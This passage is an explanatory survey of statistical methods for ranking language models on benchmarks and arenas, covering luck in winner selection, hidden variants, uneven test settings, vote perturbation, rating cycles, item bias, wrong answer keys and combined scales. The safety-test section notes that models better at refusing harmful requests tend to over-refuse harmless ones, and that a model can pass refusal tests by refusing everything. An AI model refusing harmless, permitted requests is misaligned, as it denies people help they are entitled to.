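Their method repeatedly samples a benchmark's tasks at random and ranks the models on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, each sample has 268 draws from the 500 tasks. The winner's score on the sample minus its score on the full benchmark measures how much luck helped it win. The researchers average this difference over 5,000 samples and multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on the full benchmark are less noisy. They use samples smaller than the full benchmark so that tiny gaps between nearly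 tied models, which may themselves be luck, affect the ranking less.

The estimated excess for first place ranged from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. Subtracting it on SWE-bench Verified lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That is only about 9 Elo points, but it matters for claims of a new record, because seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 percentage points.

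The same samples show how uncertain the order is. Xu and colleagues gave each model a range of plausible ranks and grouped models whose ranges overlapped at a common rank. The leading group on SWE-bench Verified had 13 of the 173 models when the ranges covered 80% of the samples, and 29 when they covered 99%.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues chose a winner using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, not for leaked answers or hidden variants, and it can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

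Fitting an item response model doesn't remove the winner's curse either. If all models take the same items, the model with the highest raw score also gets the highest ability estimate in a Rasch fit, and its lucky answers inflate that estimate.

### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so they can't tell how much to subtract from its score to correct for selection. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead over a given rival stopped being statistically significant.

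How much selective reporting biases a score depends on how closely the variants' scores are correlated, which outsiders can't observe. This correlation is hard to measure even on public models. In one family of five fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 across all the individual questions but only 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score gave equal weight to MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, and GSM8K, with about 1,300. GSM8K, the shorter test, contributed 91% of the random variation, and the models' results on it were less alike. Resampling whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions raised the correlation for the overall score to 0.92.

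Yang and Chen then examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was not significant even assuming the developer had tested only one model. Hidden selection could therefore change whether the lead was significant in at most three cases.

The model in first place was one of the three. Its lead would survive 27 hidden variants, the number found for Meta on Chatbot Arena, only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69. That requirement rises to 0.85 after allowing for errors in the method's other inputs. With a minimum correlation of 0.56, the lead would survive only eight variants. These figures are not evidence that the developer tested any hidden variants. The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer that kept building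 new variants in response to its benchmark scores.

### Uneven test settings

A score also depends on how the tester ran the model. Two important settings are reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, and the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. We can write their combined effect as an extra term, s:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + s − b

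If a model always runs with the same settings, the fit can't separate θ from s, and a better scaffold looks like higher ability. If every model gets the same boost on a particular benchmark, the fit estimates that benchmark as easier, and comparisons between models stay fair. Settings that favour some models over others bias the comparison. For example, if higher effort raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.41 logits, or 70 Elo points. A developer that runs its own model at high effort and an equally able rival at low effort will report a lead of that size.

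In the SWE-bench Verified results that Xu and colleagues used, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 79.2% with two scaffolds and 76.8% with a third, a difference of 24 Elo points. With only 500 tasks, this gap could easily be due to chance, but it is as large as the gap between first place and fifth. Prompts can also change scores, as one did for GLM-5.2 when it raised the model's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests.

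One solution is to treat each combination of model and settings as a separate competitor, as Xu and colleagues do. This makes clear what each ability refers to but leaves fewer results for each competitor. Another is to run some models on the same items with both settings and estimate s from the difference. That works well only if the effect is similar for other models and tasks, but extra reasoning may help much more with mathematics than with factual recall. Developers that try many settings and publish the best result also gain from luck, as they do when they choose among variants.

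### Rankings that depend on a few votes

When the top models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which one comes first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) measured how many votes would have to change to produce a different leader. On several large arena datasets, changing well under 1% of the votes was enough if the researchers picked the most influential ones. Changing the same number at random had almost no effect on the overall ranking. The leader was harder to change on a few datasets, including MT-Bench, a smaller set of expert and student judgments.

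Swapping two nearly tied models takes only a small change in their ratings, so these results don't mean that the ratings are badly wrong. When the researchers required the new order to be clear after allowing for the confidence intervals, a swap took about 13 times as many changes on average. In some datasets, changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough to meet this stricter requirement.

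Arenas can look for suspicious voting but won't catch all of it. LMSYS tested a method that compares each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs. Its stricter setting flagged 13 of 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and 1 of 25 normal users. Arenas can also show a range of possible ranks for each model, which makes close contests easier to recognise. Sargent and colleagues note that the top model's range on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 ran from 1st to 29th.

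## When one number cannot describe a model's strength

Even if an arena publishes every vote and tests every model with the same settings, its ratings can mislead if a single number doesn't describe how the models perform. The Bradley-Terry ratings are then a compromise between conflicting results that depends on which pairs met most often.

### How the schedule changes the ratings

The estimating equation sets a model's wins equal to its expected wins. If pᵢⱼ is i's win rate against j over nᵢⱼ games, moving everything to one side gives:

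Σⱼ nᵢⱼ [pᵢⱼ − σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)] = 0

The term in brackets is a residual, the actual win rate minus the predicted one. If the Bradley-Terry equation is right, the true abilities make every residual zero apart from chance, so it doesn't matter how many games each pair played. No set of abilities can do this if the equation is wrong, so the fit can only make each model's residuals cancel out, with more weight on pairs that met more often.

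Suppose A and B each win half their games against the other, A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. The games between A and B suggest that they are equally strong, but their games against C suggest that A is 0.98 logits, or 170 Elo points, stronger, because A's odds of beating C are 4 and B's are 1.5. The table shows the fitted gap when A and B play C equally often.

| Share of games between A and B | A's fitted lead over B, in Elo points |
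|---|---|
| 0% | 170 |
| 10% | 110 |
| One-third | 49 |
| 50% | 29 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 98% | 1 |

The win probabilities are the same in every row. With equal numbers of games for all three pairs, the fit predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, A beats C 73% and B beats C 67%. Each prediction is wrong by seven percentage points, and each model's two errors cancel out. Collecting more games on the same schedule narrows the confidence intervals around these predictions but does not correct them.

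Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that this happens whenever the true logits are not additive. Their proof uses schedules with only one path between any two competitors, so the fitted rating gap is the sum of the true logits along that path. Schedules whose paths have different sums therefore give different ratings. Here the path through C gives a gap of 170 points and the direct path gives 0. They also prove that any fixed, connected schedule leads to a single set of ratings, so a leaderboard can look stable until its schedule changes.

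The schedule can even reverse a ranking. Suppose M and N each beat C 60% of the time and D 90% of the time, C beats D 60% of the time, and M beats N 55% of the time, so M is the better model. If M plays only C, N plays only D, and C and D play each other, M's fitted odds of beating D are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while N's are 9, so the fit puts N 241 Elo points ahead of M.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that such reversals can persist with unlimited data. When all pairs meet equally often, the fit ranks models by win rate. That order is correct if the stronger of any two models does at least as well as the weaker one against every opponent.

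### Cycles

Sometimes no such order exists. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, explains that cycles can arise when competitors differ in several respects and different respects decide different comparisons. Suppose an arena's prompts are split equally between coding, mathematics and writing, and the better model always wins:

| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
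|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | X | Y | Z |
| Mathematics | Y | Z | X |
| Writing | Z | X | Y |

If model X beats model Y on two-thirds of prompts, Y beats Z on two-thirds, and Z beats X on two-thirds, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities exactly only if every set of three competitors meets this condition:

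logit(i beats j) + logit(j beats k) + logit(k beats i) = 0

In the earlier example with A, B and C, the sum is 0 + 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98, so the condition fails even though there is no cycle. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) also measures departures from the Bradley-Terry model in logits.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from the board game Go. AlphaGo using its value network beat AlphaGo using its policy network 70% of the time. The policy version always beat another program, Zen, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

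Their alternative, multidimensional Elo, gives each competitor two more numbers, u and v:

logit(i beats j) = θᵢ − θⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

If we plot each competitor at the point (u, v), the extra term favours i when j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i. Three competitors spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle. This version predicted all three favourites correctly, although a model with three numbers per program should fit more closely than a model with one. In their work on Inclusion Arena, Wang and colleagues describe a variant that uses only u and v and reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when every v equals 1.

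Cycles also let duplicate entries change the ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and all pairs meet equally often. All three get the same rating. If a developer enters a second copy of C, B gains an opponent it nearly always beats and A gains one it nearly always loses to, so the fit puts B 179 Elo points above A.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to prevent this. It chooses a weighted mix of opponents that no other mix beats on average, then scores each competitor by its average logit against that mix. In the example, A and B each get a weight of one-third and the two copies of C share the remaining third, so all the scores stay equal.

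Nash averaging also has drawbacks. A small change in the results can change the weights sharply, and users can't give more weight to the opponents or tasks they care about. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the weight, so the other models' scores depend entirely on their games against it, which they mostly lose. These games may provide little information about how the other models compare, as with o3 on Arena-Hard.

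*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises further objections. Nash averaging may base its scores on only a few tasks even when many are available, and a method that ignores duplicate tasks does not let evaluators give important tasks more weight. People can still manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies of competitors. α-Rank, a later game-theoretic method, can rank general-purpose agents only after someone puts scores from different tasks on a common scale.

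### How far do real arena votes depart from the equation?

Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley-Terry equation on eight datasets, including about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, and rejected it on all eight. Their usual test did not reject it on the arena data, but a second version did (p = 0.001).

With so many votes, even a small departure can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore compared how well several methods predicted each result from the earlier ones. Lower scores are better on the measure they used, and always guessing 50% scores 0.693. On the arena data, Elo scored 0.6607, a method with four numbers per model scored 0.6611, and one that kept a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619. The last two methods can represent cycles, but they predicted slightly worse than Elo here.

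Their simulations suggest that this is because a flexible method has more to estimate, so it does worse until each competitor has played many games. The flexible methods did better than Elo on a dataset from the card game Hearthstone that had only 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each.

The arena result is good evidence that one number per model predicts the average vote about as well as more complicated alternatives. It doesn't rule out large differences on particular kinds of prompt, because none of these methods used the prompts.

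### General ability and "Claudiness"

The choice of tests affects a model's estimated strength on benchmarks just as the schedule of opponents does in head-to-head comparisons, as the two estimates of DeepSeek's lag showed. The choice matters less when models that are good at one skill also tend to be good at the others.

Models' scores on different benchmarks are quite closely correlated. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But some pairs had only five models in common, and a wide range of release dates raises the correlation, as it does with METR's time horizons.

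Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like general ability. The analysis then finds the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance.

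The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests where models carry out tasks on a computer and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch filled in each model's missing scores using the five models most similar to it, which could exaggerate how much models resemble each other.

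This profile can change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares separate indexes for the two subjects with the general one. Claude models have consistently done better at software engineering than their general index suggests. In mathematics, earlier models fell further below their general index, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it.

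A large first component doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so unrelated skills rise together. Kearns's alternative statistical model lets size influence several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It was better than the scaling-law method it was compared with at predicting results on benchmarks left out of the fit.

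The problem with a single score is clearer in safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model's overall safety score could therefore rise just because the suite had more refusal tests, which a model can pass by refusing everything.

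### Four abilities and human test-takers

Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. If higher ability always means a higher expected score, a single ability scale cannot place people above a model on one test and below it on another.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities:

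expected score = c + (1 − c) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Each benchmark has its own guessing floor c, difficulty b and four slopes, one for each ability, which set how much that ability counts on the benchmark. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that a model does on its own, and older question-answering tests. In a fit from August 2026, the best AI models were above every human group on the scientific scale, but human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles.

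The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version. But the data included human groups, whose strengths differ sharply from those of AI models, so the improvement would probably be smaller for AI models alone.

It also needed strong assumptions. Scores filled only 6% of the table, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further information, repeated runs found different sets of abilities that explained the scores about equally well. The analysts therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and favored solutions in which each release in a family of models improved on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

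### Items that favour one group of models

A one-number correction also assumes that each item is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. When it isn't, the item has differential item functioning, or DIF. We can write this as an extra term for each group of models:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b + δ

If δ is 0.5 for one group on an item, that group's odds of success are 1.65 times what its ability and the item's difficulty predict.

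To show DIF, the analyst has to compare models of equal ability, because a difference in raw success rates may only mean that one group is stronger. Suppose two families do equally well on the rest of a test, but one solves a particular item 70% of the time and the other 50%. The difference is 0.85 logits, and the analyst can check whether it is larger than chance would produce. Since other items may also favour one family, analysts usually remove suspicious items, estimate the abilities again and repeat the comparison.

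This procedure can't detect an advantage that is the same on every item, because such an advantage looks exactly like higher ability. An item with DIF isn't necessarily unfair, since it may test a skill that one group really has, such as using a computer.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They split the models' owners in half, used one half to find the items with the least DIF, and scored models in the other half on those items. The reduced test kept half the items, with the original mix of subjects and difficulty. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random tests with the same length and mix.

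The overall rankings changed little, and only 2.5–4.2% of pairs from different families switched places. But among pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point, many more did:

| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed on low-DIF items | Close pairs reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
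| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the reduced test had ordered close pairs at random, about half would have switched. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than one point was therefore almost no help in predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF items. No family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks. On the four affected benchmarks, close pairs within the same family also switched about 10 percentage points more often than on random tests, so differences between families explain only part of the effect.

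### Leaked answers and wrong answer keys

Contamination is one cause of DIF. If an item's answer leaks into some models' training data, the item becomes easier for those models than for others of equal ability. This can bias comparisons with models that never saw the answer, as in the example with link model L. Comparing models trained before and after an item's publication can reveal a leak, provided the two groups perform equally well on unpublished items.

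Wrong answer keys cause a different problem. A stronger model is normally more likely to get an item right, but if the key is wrong, it is more likely to be marked wrong, so no difficulty value can fit the results well. The errors also make the best models look too similar. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and models never give the answers in those keys. Models that answer 95% and 99.5% of the questions correctly will score about 90% and 95%, which shrinks the gap between them from 408 Elo points to 108.

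Even carefully made tests can contain such errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The versions before and after the update need separate difficulty estimates, even though the benchmark kept its name.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used an item response model to find wrong keys. They tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and gave each item a ceiling, d, as well as a guessing floor:

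p = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

For each item, they compared a fit with d = 1, where stronger models are more likely to match the answer key, with a fit with d = 0, where stronger models are less likely to match it. They flagged the item if the d = 0 fit explained the answers better.

Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answer keys. Ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%, so most of the useful information came from strong models' disagreement with the key. The researchers checked the flags against a label that GPT-5.4 chose after comparing several strong models' judgments. Both methods could therefore wrongly flag an item on which all the strong models make the same mistake.

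Wrong answer keys can also help expose contamination. A capable model that hasn't seen a wrong key should usually disagree with it. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It was a reward model, which scores other models' answers, and its training data included 40 million comparisons from public sources. The benchmark answers may have leaked into that data, or the developers may have tuned the model to the benchmark, but the model's answers alone can't show which happened.

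### What richer models need

The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate ability for each category, such as coding or mathematics. This needs no new statistical methods, but it does need much more data. Suppose a model has 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Splitting them equally among ten categories raises the standard error from about 11 Elo points overall to about 35 in each category. Each category also needs enough shared opponents or items to connect its results, and a model that is strong overall may have no results in some categories.

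Multidimensional item response models, like the four-ability index, don't require the analyst to assign each item to one category, but they add a slope to every item for each extra ability. Even one slope per item can be hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and estimated the slopes separately in each. The 25 AdvBench items with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of that steepness in the other. Adding priors raised this to 68%.

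Analysts must also decide what the abilities mean. If two abilities are x and y, we can usually replace them with x + y and x − y, adjust the slopes to match, and get exactly the same predictions. More data of the same kind can't show which pair is right. When we link two tests, the shared models or items have to cover every ability, so we can't use ten shared items that only test mathematics to link a coding scale.

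Low-rank models are a compromise between one overall ability and a separate ability for each category. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, assume that a few underlying factors generate the whole table of AI models' abilities in each category, so a vote in one category also gives some information about the others. A table of 427 models and 20 categories has 8,540 entries, but with three factors, only 1,332 independent numbers determine them all. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) applies a similar assumption to the win probabilities, which allows for cycles.

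The method needs category labels for the votes, and it corrects for how often the arena chooses each pair and category. It assumes that a few shared factors explain the models' abilities, which is least likely to hold for specialists. If one model is exceptionally good at a language that hardly affects the other models' results, those factors may not capture this, and the fit will pull the model's estimated ability in that language towards what its other results predict. Each category also has its own zero point, so the scores can show that one model is better than another at coding, but not that models in general are better at coding than at writing.

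### The case for a single scale

Estimating a single ability takes much less data than any of these alternatives, and that ability explains far more of the variation in ordinary benchmark scores than any other factor Epoch found. It also predicts new arena votes and benchmark scores that were left out of the fit. If a company wants to use a model for a task that nobody has tested, the model's general ability gives a reasonable first guess at how well it will do.

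Large gaps on a single scale are also fairly robust to the choice of items, since only a small share of all Zheng and Yang's pairs reversed. Small gaps and the ratings of specialised models are more sensitive to that choice. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

How well general ability predicts new skills depends on why models' current skills improve together. Epoch's article on Claudiness discusses two explanations. A single ability may improve performance on many tasks, so a model with a high index should also do well on unfamiliar ones. Or developers may be improving many separate skills at once because customers want them all, and the index would then be little help in predicting a skill that nobody has worked on. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch suggests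 testing whether general ability still predicts scores on unusual tasks that models haven't trained on, but it is hard to know which tasks are unusual without knowing what the training data contained.

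## Combining arena votes and benchmark results on one scale

Arenas and benchmarks both give abilities in logits, and many models have results from both, so it is tempting to fit all the results together. The obstacle is that a benchmark result compares a model with an item, while a vote compares two models that answered the same prompt. The prompt's difficulty cancels out of that comparison:

(θᵢ − b) − (θⱼ − b) = θᵢ − θⱼ

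### What votes leave out

Suppose that each answer either succeeds or fails, with the chance that the Rasch model gives, and that voters choose the successful answer whenever there is exactly one. If model i has an ability of 1 and model j has an ability of 0, prompts of three difficulties would give these results:

| Difficulty | Both succeed | Only i succeeds | Only j succeeds | Both fail | i's share of decisive votes |
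|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 1% | 73% |
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 13% | 13% | 73% |
| 3 | 1% | 11% | 4% | 84% | 73% |

Model i wins 73% of the decisive votes in every row, so its rating lead is the same whether the models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. A model could therefore rank first in an arena and still answer most prompts badly.

Only the votes that choose neither answer give any sign of prompt difficulty. Chatbot Arena had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" among 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. A fit that treats both as half-wins loses the distinction between them. The separate buttons are still an imperfect measure of difficulty, because voters may pick the less bad of two failures. That might be why Tang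 and colleagues found extra ties on the easiest prompts but not on the hardest.

Prompts can also have different slopes. A prompt's slope multiplies the ability gap between the two models, so votes can show how sharply the prompt separates models. They can't show how hard the prompt is, because difficulty cancels out when both models answer the same prompt.

A second obstacle is that one logit on a benchmark may not equal one logit in arena votes. A model with ten times its opponent's odds of answering correctly might win only 60% of votes if voters miss many errors or care more about tone. A joint fit therefore has to estimate the conversion factor between the two units.

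Search engines face a similar problem, and Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) solved it in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* by adding absolute judgments. An AI judge compared the documents found for each query, but the resulting Bradley-Terry scores had a different zero and unit for every query. The judge also answered the same five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether its topic was relevant to whether it covered the topic in depth. The researchers then fitted a 2PL model to those answers to shift and stretch each query's scores onto one scale. The correlation between a query's average score and its average grade from human annotators rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The method works only if the judge applies the five questions in the same way to every query.

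### How DualEval joins the two

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, use benchmark items as the absolute part. They gave 18 frontier models questions in four domains, and each model answered every question once:

| Domain | Benchmark items | Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 300 | 300 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 200 |
| Other specialist knowledge | 300 | 300 |
| Everyday requests | 0 | 500 |

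A reward model, rather than human voters, scored these answers. Arena trained the model on more than five million human preferences, and four of the nine authors are affiliated with Arena. On pairs where the human choice was known, the model picked the same winner 88% of the time in mathematics and 72–74% in the other domains.

Such a reward model can rank models well even when many of its predictions are wrong, because random errors average out over many prompts. Arena also uses one to give new models provisional scores. In *autoeval scores*, Arena reports that the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes.

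DualEval uses the 2PL model to estimate pᵢ, the probability that model i succeeds on a given question. For benchmark items, it fits these probabilities directly to the models' right and wrong answers.

For arena prompts, the researchers first turn reward scores into preferences. If one answer scores one standard deviation higher than another, the target is a 73% preference for it. The fit then tries to match these targets with:

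P(i preferred to j) = σ(γ(pᵢ − pⱼ))

The number γ converts a difference in success probability into a strength of preference. The fit estimates it, starting from a default of 4.

This formula subtracts probabilities instead of logits, so difficulty no longer cancels out. With a slope of 1 and γ at 4, it predicts that model i from the table would win 72% of comparisons on the prompt of difficulty 0 but 57% on the other two prompts. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 73% for all three.

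If one model's answer to a prompt is preferred to another's 57% of the time, that comparison alone can't show whether the prompt is too easy or too hard. Comparing 18 models is more informative, because a hard prompt mostly separates the strong models from one another and an easy one separates the weak ones. But if all 18 answers get similar scores, the prompt could still be too easy or too hard.

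DualEval therefore treats pairs of bad answers separately. If even the better answer in a pair has a low reward score, the fit ignores which one scored higher and adds a penalty:

−ln(1 − pᵢ) − ln(1 − pⱼ)

The penalty is smallest when both success probabilities are close to zero, so it pushes the prompt's difficulty up or the two models' abilities down. The fit also excludes near-ties.

In coding, removing this penalty barely changed how well the fit predicted preferences (77.1% accuracy, down from 77.8%). But it made the fit much worse at recognising pairs in which both answers were bad, because preferences alone give little information about whether either answer was good. Given one such pair and one other pair, the fit with the penalty rated the bad pair as more likely to fail 90% of the time. Without the penalty, it did so 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

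However, "bad" is relative here, because the cut-off marks the lowest-scoring 15% of pairs in each domain. The fit would therefore count some answers as failures even if every answer were excellent. Only the benchmark items have a fixed standard of success.

The joint fit minimises the sum of all the parts:

total loss = benchmark loss + preference loss + 0.2 × both-bad penalty + a small penalty on extreme values

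The researchers averaged each loss and gave the two equal weight, even though the 300 coding prompts produce up to 45,900 pairs of answers, compared with 5,400 benchmark results. They chose these weights rather than deriving them from the data.

### Do the two sources agree?

The table compares three rankings of the same 18 models: one from benchmark items only, one from arena prompts only, and one from the joint fit.

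| Rank correlation | Coding | Mathematics | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-only with arena-only | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Joint with benchmark-only | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Joint with arena-only | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The joint ranking lies between the arena and benchmark rankings, but not always in the middle. In mathematics it is almost the same as the benchmark ranking, while in other knowledge it is closer to the arena ranking. Equal weights in the loss therefore don't give the two sources equal influence.

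A simple average of the arena and benchmark scores would produce similar correlations, so these don't show that the joint fit measures a common ability. If two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of r, their average has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each. That gives about 0.94 in coding, 0.89 in mathematics and 0.92 in other knowledge. The formula is only approximate for rankings, but the joint fit's two correlations average slightly below these values in all three domains.

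The random choice of questions can't explain why the benchmark and arena rankings disagree in mathematics. Across resamples of the questions, a typical model's 95% range covered only three places in the benchmark ranking and two in the arena ranking. With so little noise, two measures of the same ability would correlate far more strongly than 0.57. The correlation could be noticeably different for another set of 18 models, though, and including much weaker models would probably raise it.

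Predictions of left-out arena comparisons also suggest that the sources measure different things:

| Accuracy on left-out arena pairs | Coding | Mathematics | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-only fit | 73% | 64% | 70% |
| Joint fit | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| Arena-only fit | 81% | 73% | 81% |

The joint fit, which adds benchmark results to arena votes, did 3–5 points worse at predicting preferences than the arena-only fit. If both sources measured one ability, adding benchmark results should have improved the predictions, or at least not harmed them. However, some of the loss may come from the joint fit's different preference formula.

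The strongest argument for the joint fit is that its rankings depend less on the choice of reward model. The researchers repeated the analysis with a public reward model that agreed less often with people. In coding, the rankings from the two reward models had a correlation of 0.42 when fitted to arena data alone and 0.96 when fitted jointly. DualEval had no benchmark items for everyday requests, and there its rankings from the two reward models had a correlation of 0.25.

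The benchmark items stabilize the ranking when the preference data are poor. But both joint fits used the same benchmark results, and any shared data would make two rankings more alike, so the stability doesn't show that the joint ranking is a better measure of what people prefer.

### A shared scale or a weighted compromise?

Since July 2026, Arena has offered an optional leaderboard that combines votes with fact-checks. AI search agents estimate how likely each claim in an answer is to be true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. Arena then fits a single Bradley-Terry model to both, with 75% of the weight on votes and 25% on factual comparisons.

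Arena calls votes and fact-checks "largely orthogonal" signals, and the ratings depend on how much weight each gets. As fact-checks get more weight, OpenAI's GPT models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude models fall or stay level. If both signals measured the same ability, changing the weight would mainly change the margins of error.

DualEval has the same structure, with correctness in place of factuality. Its scale is best read as a weighted compromise between correctness and preference, most clearly in mathematics. This can still be useful to a company that wants answers to be both correct and pleasant to read, but the company should choose the weights to suit its purpose. Publishing the ranking at several weights would show which models' positions depend on them. Giving each model separate abilities for correctness and preference would avoid the need to choose weights, but would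 produce two rankings.

The compromise is riskier when models have different kinds of results. DualEval's 18 models all answered both kinds of question, so the study doesn't test whether a model with only votes can be compared with one that has only benchmark scores. In mathematics, the vote ranking accounts for only about a third (0.57²) of the variation in the benchmark ranking. A model that people like but that often makes mistakes would be rated too highly if it had only votes.

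### Strict and lenient judges

Judges are a third source of uneven difficulty. A strict judge lowers a model's score just as a hard question does, so the many-facet Rasch model subtracts the judge's severity, α:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b − α

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) applied a similar correction, with a slope for each item, to 820 reasoning problems. Five AI judges marked the answers of 53 test-takers, nearly all of them AI models at particular reasoning settings. The judges' average marks differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, which near a score of 50% equals about 0.33 logits, or 57 Elo points. After the correction, ability estimates from any one judge's marks differed from the five-judge estimates by no more than about 0.13 logits on average, and no test-taker moved more than three places in the ranking.

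A judge's severity hardly affects the ranking if the same judge marks every model. It matters when different judges mark different models, or when one judge's standards change. Chen and colleagues found such a change among Arena's voters in 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose within votes by the same person, and after they adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty.

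In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. This is what we would expect if voters became stricter, because severity cancels in a comparison just as difficulty does:

(θᵢ − b − α) − (θⱼ − b − α) = θᵢ − θⱼ

Voters' rising standards can be mistaken for harder prompts on any joint scale that uses "both are bad" votes to estimate difficulty. In 14 pairs of models that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the two models in a pair are equally strong and fail independently, prompts becoming 0.36 logits (63 Elo points) harder would produce the same rise. Unchanged models can serve as anchors to correct for this. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other pairs and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

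### Judge effects that don't cancel

A judge who prefers whichever answer comes first, or answers from a particular company, treats the two answers differently, so these effects remain in a comparison. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add terms for them to the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena does for its voters' biases:

logit(A preferred to B) = θ_A − θ_B + position effect + (affinity for A − affinity for B)

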